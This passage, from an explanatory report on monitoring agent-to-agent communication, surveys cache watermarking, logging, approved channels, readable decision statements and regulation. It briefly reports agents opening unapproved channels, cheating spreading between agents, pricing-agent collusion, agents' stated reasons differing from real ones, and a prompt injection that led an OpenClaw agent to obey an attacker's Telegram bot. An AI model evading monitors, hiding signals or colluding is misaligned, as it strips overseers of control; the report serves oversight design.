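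*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) instead puts a hidden watermark into the numbers themselves. The system recognised the mark in all 1,500 transfers on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It also recognised the mark after deliberate tampering, so finding a mark doesn't prove that a cache is intact. But if the first agent's mark has disappeared by the end of a chain, an agent in between must have discarded what it received. The method can't detect an agent that keeps its input and adds something harmful.

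A third kind of safeguard removes information from a cache before an agent sends it. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that makes private inputs harder to recover from shared caches. In one test with four Qwen3-4B agents, a measure of leaked information fell from 0.58 to 0.20, while the task score fell only from 0.72 to 0.71. The benefits were similar with Gemma and Llama models of up to 9 billion parameters and Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion. The filter protects privacy but doesn't detect misconduct, and it might also remove information an overseer would want.

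Even a perfect decoder would show only what a message contained, not how it affected the receiver. Zhang and Emu found that latent messages lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on school maths problems by 1 percentage point overall. A message from an unrelated problem lowered it by 6.2 points, while the content of the right message added back 5.2, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. Both effects appeared to be reversed for Qwen3-8B.

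Liu describes a division in which agents use text for final answers and latent messages for the steps in between. The fruit fly case shows a risk of this division, because the answer looked fine and the mistake was in the steps. If a sender built its cache from ordinary text, the firm can avoid most of the decoding problem by storing that text and giving it to the monitor. This doesn't work if the sender also reasoned in internal states that it never turned into words.

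### When people remain the limit

Reviewing alerts takes roughly t(fN + dM) of people's time each day, where t is the time per alert, N and M are the daily numbers of harmless and harmful messages, f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. One reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alert can handle 48 in an eight-hour day. If 8 of those are real, at most 40 can be false, so with a million messages a day, f can be no higher than 0.004 per cent.

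OpenAI's alerts were rare enough to meet a target like this, at least for coding. For monitoring to keep pace, the log also has to include every channel the agents use, and the monitor has to be able to interpret it. At least some of the monitors have to make different mistakes from the agents. Software also has to be able to hold an action until a reviewer has decided, or reverse it afterwards, because a review within 30 minutes is too late for an agent that orders a pump in one minute. Programming often meets these conditions, since a firm can test a change before using it and undo it afterwards.

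Human review still limits how many alerts can be handled when they raise questions of judgement. Managers may disagree about whether the factory should have repaired the old pump, which leaves no agreed answer for calculating a monitor's error rate. More computing can still help reviewers by gathering the evidence for each alert. If this cut the time for a review from ten minutes to two, 1,008 alerts would take 34 hours instead of 168. But reviewers would be relying on a model's choice of evidence, and they would have to use some of the time saved to check that choice against the original records.

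## What can be required of agents' channels, and at what cost?

A monitor can read only the channels it is connected to, and a reviewer can judge an order only with an explanation of it. Firms and governments can make rules about monitors' access to channels and about explanations for orders. The table compares five such rules by the oversight each would restore to the people in charge.

| Rule | What people get back | What it can miss |
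|---|---|---|
| Agents use only approved channels | They know where to look | Signals in ordinary actions, such as the size of an order |
| Software logs everything under a stable identity for each agent | A record of who did what, and when | Reasons that no agent wrote down |
| Agents write a readable statement at each important decision, and use any format in between | An explanation they can read in a minute | Whatever the statement omits or gets wrong |
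| A person approves consequential acts | A chance to stop them | Harm from many small acts, and careless approvals |
| One named agent or person answers for the whole job | Somebody to ask | Problems that this agent or person can't see |

Some of the rules depend on others. For example, an approved channel is of little use to an investigator who can't tell which agent used it.

### Closing channels and recording the rest

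*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes one way to enforce approved channels. Every message goes through a program called a coordinator, which checks the message's form, the sender's authority and compliance with the shared workspace's policies. The coordinator then delivers and logs the messages it accepts. In the pump example, it could reject an order from purchasing if finance had not released the money. A faulty or compromised coordinator could corrupt the log. Digital signatures and links between entries make later changes easier to detect, but the firm still has to keep the coordinator secure.

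Approved channels help only if agents can't find others, and OpenAI's agents found others in July. Outsiders can also get an agent to open a new one. Reid and colleagues describe how Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated this on an agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework. The researchers got hidden instructions to the agent, which then set up a new chat connection and began answering messages from an attacker's bot on Telegram. Reid and colleagues recommend listing the services an agent may contact and blocking everything else.

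A firm can also record activity without relying on the agents' own software to report it. *AgentSight* (2025) does this at the network and at the kernel, the core of the operating system. It records the files an agent opens, the programs it starts, and any programs those start. A system like this could have recorded the traffic to July's message board even though nobody thought of the board as a channel. But it would record a KV cache only as a block of data, and it might miss caches that two agents exchange inside the server running their model.

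The log should identify each running copy of an agent, not just the model. If forty copies of the maintenance agent share one account, an investigator can't tell which one asked for the pump. Reid and colleagues also recommend linking each copy to a named owner, and logging both each message and what the agent receiving it understood. Suppose the maintenance agent writes "within 30 days", meaning that the new pump must be running by then, but the purchasing agent takes it as the delivery date. A record of what the purchasing agent understood would show where the misunderstanding began.

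*The Agent Board* (2026) describes a shared board that attaches the author to every post and keeps a lasting record. The software does both regardless of how the agents behave. People and agents read the record with the same tools. This is convenient, but letting agents see everything can sometimes do harm. Woodgate, Collins and colleagues point out in *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems* that agents with more information may pursue their own aims more efficiently and leave the group worse off. For example, agents that can see who belongs to their own group may cooperate with its members and turn against everyone else. In Vaid's experiments, cheating spread because agents could see their teammates' code. A firm can therefore have good reason to give its auditors the full log and each agent only the part it needs.

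### Bohr's four parts

Logs and approvals usually deal with one message or action at a time. Bohr (2026), in *Coordination transparency*, argues that this is a mistake when the outcome depends on how machines coordinate. An interface may suggest that a person is in control while the agents settle matters among themselves, which Bohr calls a "governance illusion". Bohr proposes watching and steering the coordination itself, through four components. They might work like this for the pumps:

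- **Interaction logging** records which agents dealt with each other and what they exchanged.
- **Live coordination monitoring** looks for patterns while the work is going on. It might show that finance has approved all of maintenance's last 300 requests.
- **Intervention hooks** are places where somebody can step in, for instance by pausing payments for pumps without shutting down the whole network.
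- **Boundary conditions** limit what the agents can do together. The firm might cap their combined spending at $50,000 a day, however they divide it into orders.

This approach makes most sense when every part of the work looks fine separately, as it did for the teams that built sepsis software without testing the whole system. But someone has to know which patterns are bad. Finance may have approved 300 requests because all of them were reasonable or because it has stopped checking, and the pattern alone doesn't show which. The hooks also have to pause orders automatically to give people time to use them.

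### Readable statements at points of decision

Reid and colleagues use the term "legibility collapse" for agents' communication gradually becoming unintelligible to humans. This can happen even when the agents aren't hiding anything. Agents that work together repeatedly keep the shorthand that succeeds, newcomers adopt it, and it becomes hard to change because everyone relies on it. If nobody is responsible for keeping messages readable, nothing stops this process. Reid and colleagues present it mainly as something that could happen in large, open networks.

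Their remedy is to let agents work in whatever format suits them but require a readable account whenever one hands work to another. The account would give the objective, the sender, the receiver, the task and the relevant background. It can also help the agents avoid mistakes. In one of their examples, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in one sentence. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot had to fill in a form, the booking agent would see that the airport and cabin class were blank, and would stop and ask.

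The reasons in the statement may not be the ones behind the decision, and Reid and colleagues accept that this risk remains. Suppose the maintenance agent writes, "Vibration in pump 4 is above the limit, and a repair would last less than six months." An auditor can check both claims against the sensor data and the repair estimate. But both could be true and still not be why the agent asked for a new pump, since it might have asked for one even if they were false.

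To test for this, the firm can rerun the agent with normal vibration readings. If 18 of 20 runs still end in a request for a new pump, the vibration probably wasn't decisive. The statement could still be honest, because the short life of a repair might have been reason enough. The firm can also give a model from another developer only the statement and the evidence it cites. If that model usually chooses a repair, something missing from the statement may have influenced the original decision, or the two models may weigh the evidence differently.

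It is more reliable to let the finance agent receive only the form. The form then records everything the maintenance agent told the finance agent, though not what led the maintenance agent to say it.

Reid and colleagues advise developers not to base training rewards on agents' messages or the scores that monitors give them, to avoid a mistake like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. They also suggest having software rephrase messages before delivery, which can block many but not all hidden signals.

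So the objection is right that a statement doesn't prove an agent's reasons. But it is a weaker argument against requiring statements, because even a false statement gives an investigator specific claims to check, which a bare order does not.

### Approval, and someone to answer for the whole

An approval can be out of date by the time an agent acts on it. In another of Reid and colleagues' illustrations, a buyer authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A complete log would record this mistake, but to prevent it, the system has to check the agent's authority again at the moment of purchase.

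Reid and colleagues also propose that both sides' agents restate the terms before they commit, and that deals take effect only after a cooling-off period. These measures restore some of the delay that agents remove. The delay would probably cost more than it saved on a $20 part, but for a pump that the supplier won't take back, a day's wait may be the only time a person can still change the outcome.

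People also need time to review properly. Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the cap, the system has to slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The agents' speed then depends on how fast people can review their work, which protects oversight but gives up some of the benefit of using agents.

If ten agents each make a reasonable choice and the choices combine to cause harm, investigators can't identify a culprit even from a perfect log. Reid and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will be accountable in such cases. The experiment with a safety lead suggests that an agent in this role can improve the work and make it easier to investigate. But an agent can't bear legal liability or lose its job, so a person has to be accountable. That person needs the power to stop the agents, because without it they could be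 blamed for the harm but couldn't prevent it.

### When nobody governs the whole network

A factory can impose all five rules on its own agents, but not on a supplier's. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

Under **singular governance**, one organisation controls every agent. It can choose the channels, keep the logs and shut everything down.

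Under **federated governance**, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do when they join an online marketplace. Each sees only its own agents' records, so the rules have to include a way to combine them. Reid and colleagues propose a shared system of identities and a log in which each participant signs the entries for its own agents. Signing commits the participant to an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. The marketplace can also watch for patterns that no member could see alone, such as prices that rise together.

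In **open environments**, agents interact with unknown agents on the public internet, and no one has authority over them all. A firm can restrict what its own agents do, treat everything they receive as untrusted, and refuse to deal with agents that have no verifiable identity. But it can't make anyone else's agents keep logs or write readable messages.

A firm can change tiers without noticing. If the factory built its purchasing agent to deal with a salesperson, and the supplier later replaces that salesperson with an agent, the factory becomes part of a network it only partly controls.

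Identity is the clearest gap in open environments. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people. A hundred agents that vouch for a supplier might therefore all belong to the supplier. Websites once had a similar problem, and Let's Encrypt, which issues free certificates, made it easy for browsers to check which site they had reached. Technical standards for agents' identities exist, but Reid and colleagues found no widely trusted body that issues the identities. They suggest that a government-funded standards body may be best placed to organise one. Until such a body exists, nobody can require readable messages across the whole network, and a careful firm can only limit its exposure.

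### Too little and too much

Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them in their own work, for *So There's a Catch-22 Here*. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had other jobs, such as design or product management. The participants disagreed about what transparency meant. One developer wanted to know what information an agent had at every moment, because a bad decision might start with bad information. Another complained that agents "talk a lot" and produce so much information that it is hard to keep track, and wanted a way to jump to the relevant part of a conversation.

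Naik and colleagues conclude that these needs can conflict. The detail that helps a developer find a fault may overwhelm an ordinary user, while a summary that suits the user may leave out what an auditor needs. This is a reason to keep the full log and build different views of it. A manager could start with a statement about the pump and then open the messages it is based on, while a developer could start with the messages. The firm would still have to decide what the manager sees first, and most managers will probably read only that.

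The "catch-22" in the title is about timing. One participant called transparency essential for trust, but thought potential customers would first want proof that a system worked. Another observed that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something goes wrong. By then, the firm may not have recorded the messages that would explain the failure. These are the opinions of a few enthusiasts at one company and don't show how much transparency helps, but they suggest that firms may not keep good records early on unless somebody requires it.

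### What the law and the White House commitments require

The EU AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and firms must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that people be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it.

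These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as lifts.

Neither article mentions messages between agents. Article 12 covers events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, which could well include a message that led to a harmful decision, but it doesn't require the message to be in a language people can read. A firm might argue that a stored KV cache counts as a record, though it would struggle to show that anyone could interpret the system's output, as Article 14 requires. Of the Act's provisions, Article 86 comes closest to requiring readable statements. It gives people a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions that seriously affect them, such as a refused loan.

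An ordinary factory's pump order would probably not count as high-risk, so none of this would apply to it. A water company's agents might be covered if they acted as a safety component of the water supply.

In the United States, companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that, as the White House puts these into practice, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These terms don't cover the form of agents' messages. The standards could still give auditors access to agents' logs, which would matter a great deal in a case like July's, when outside investigators depended on OpenAI's cooperation. But the commitments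 apply only to the companies that made them, not to the many firms that use their models.

### Who would pay for readable messages?

Unless the law requires readable messages, firms will keep them only if they are worth the cost. In an illustrative case, two competing firms each spend $100,000 a month on messages between their agents, and readable messages cost 20 per cent more, or $20,000. If only one firm pays for them, it loses customers worth $15,000 a month in profit to the other, which can charge lower prices.

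Readable messages also benefit the firm that uses them, because it makes fewer mistakes and can investigate them faster. The table shows each firm's monthly gain or loss compared with when neither firm uses readable messages.

| Benefit to the firm itself | If only this firm has them | If both firms have them | Gain from breaking a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | +$5,000 | +$20,000 | none |
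| $25,000 | −$10,000 | +$5,000 | $10,000 |
| $10,000 | −$25,000 | −$10,000 | $25,000 |

If the benefit were $40,000, each firm would use readable messages whatever its competitor did. A firm would break even at $35,000, which is the extra cost plus the lost business.

At $25,000, both firms would be better off if both used readable messages, but each would gain by dropping them. A common rule, such as a law, an industry standard or a marketplace's terms of membership, helps here. The firms might welcome one, but someone has to enforce it. If an auditor has a one in 20 chance of catching a violation in any month, the fine must exceed $200,000 to outweigh the $10,000 gain. A reward could replace the fine. For example, an insurer could reduce premiums by a little over $10,000 a month for firms whose messages its auditors can read.

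At $10,000 a month, the firms would rather have no rule, and the fine would have to be more than $500,000. A government might still be right to impose the rule if customers, suppliers or the public gained more than $10,000 a month from each firm's readable messages. Similarly, Reid and colleagues argue that a marketplace can't rely on its members to adopt controls against collusion between pricing agents voluntarily, because the firms that deploy the agents profit from collusion while their customers pay higher prices.

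The 20 per cent figure may be too low. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, teams that communicated in text used three to four times as many tokens as teams that passed caches. If readable messages tripled the cost in this example, they would add $200,000 a month, and few firms would choose to pay that.

Requiring readable statements only for decisions would cost much less. If one message in 20 accompanies a decision, and statements are about as long as other messages, the extra cost falls from $20,000 to $1,000 a month, or from $200,000 to $10,000 if text costs three times as much. The firm would lose the readable discussion between decisions, where someone might have asked whether a repair would be enough. It could recover some of that discussion by adding a box for alternatives and objections to the form, and having the software reject any order that leaves the box empty.
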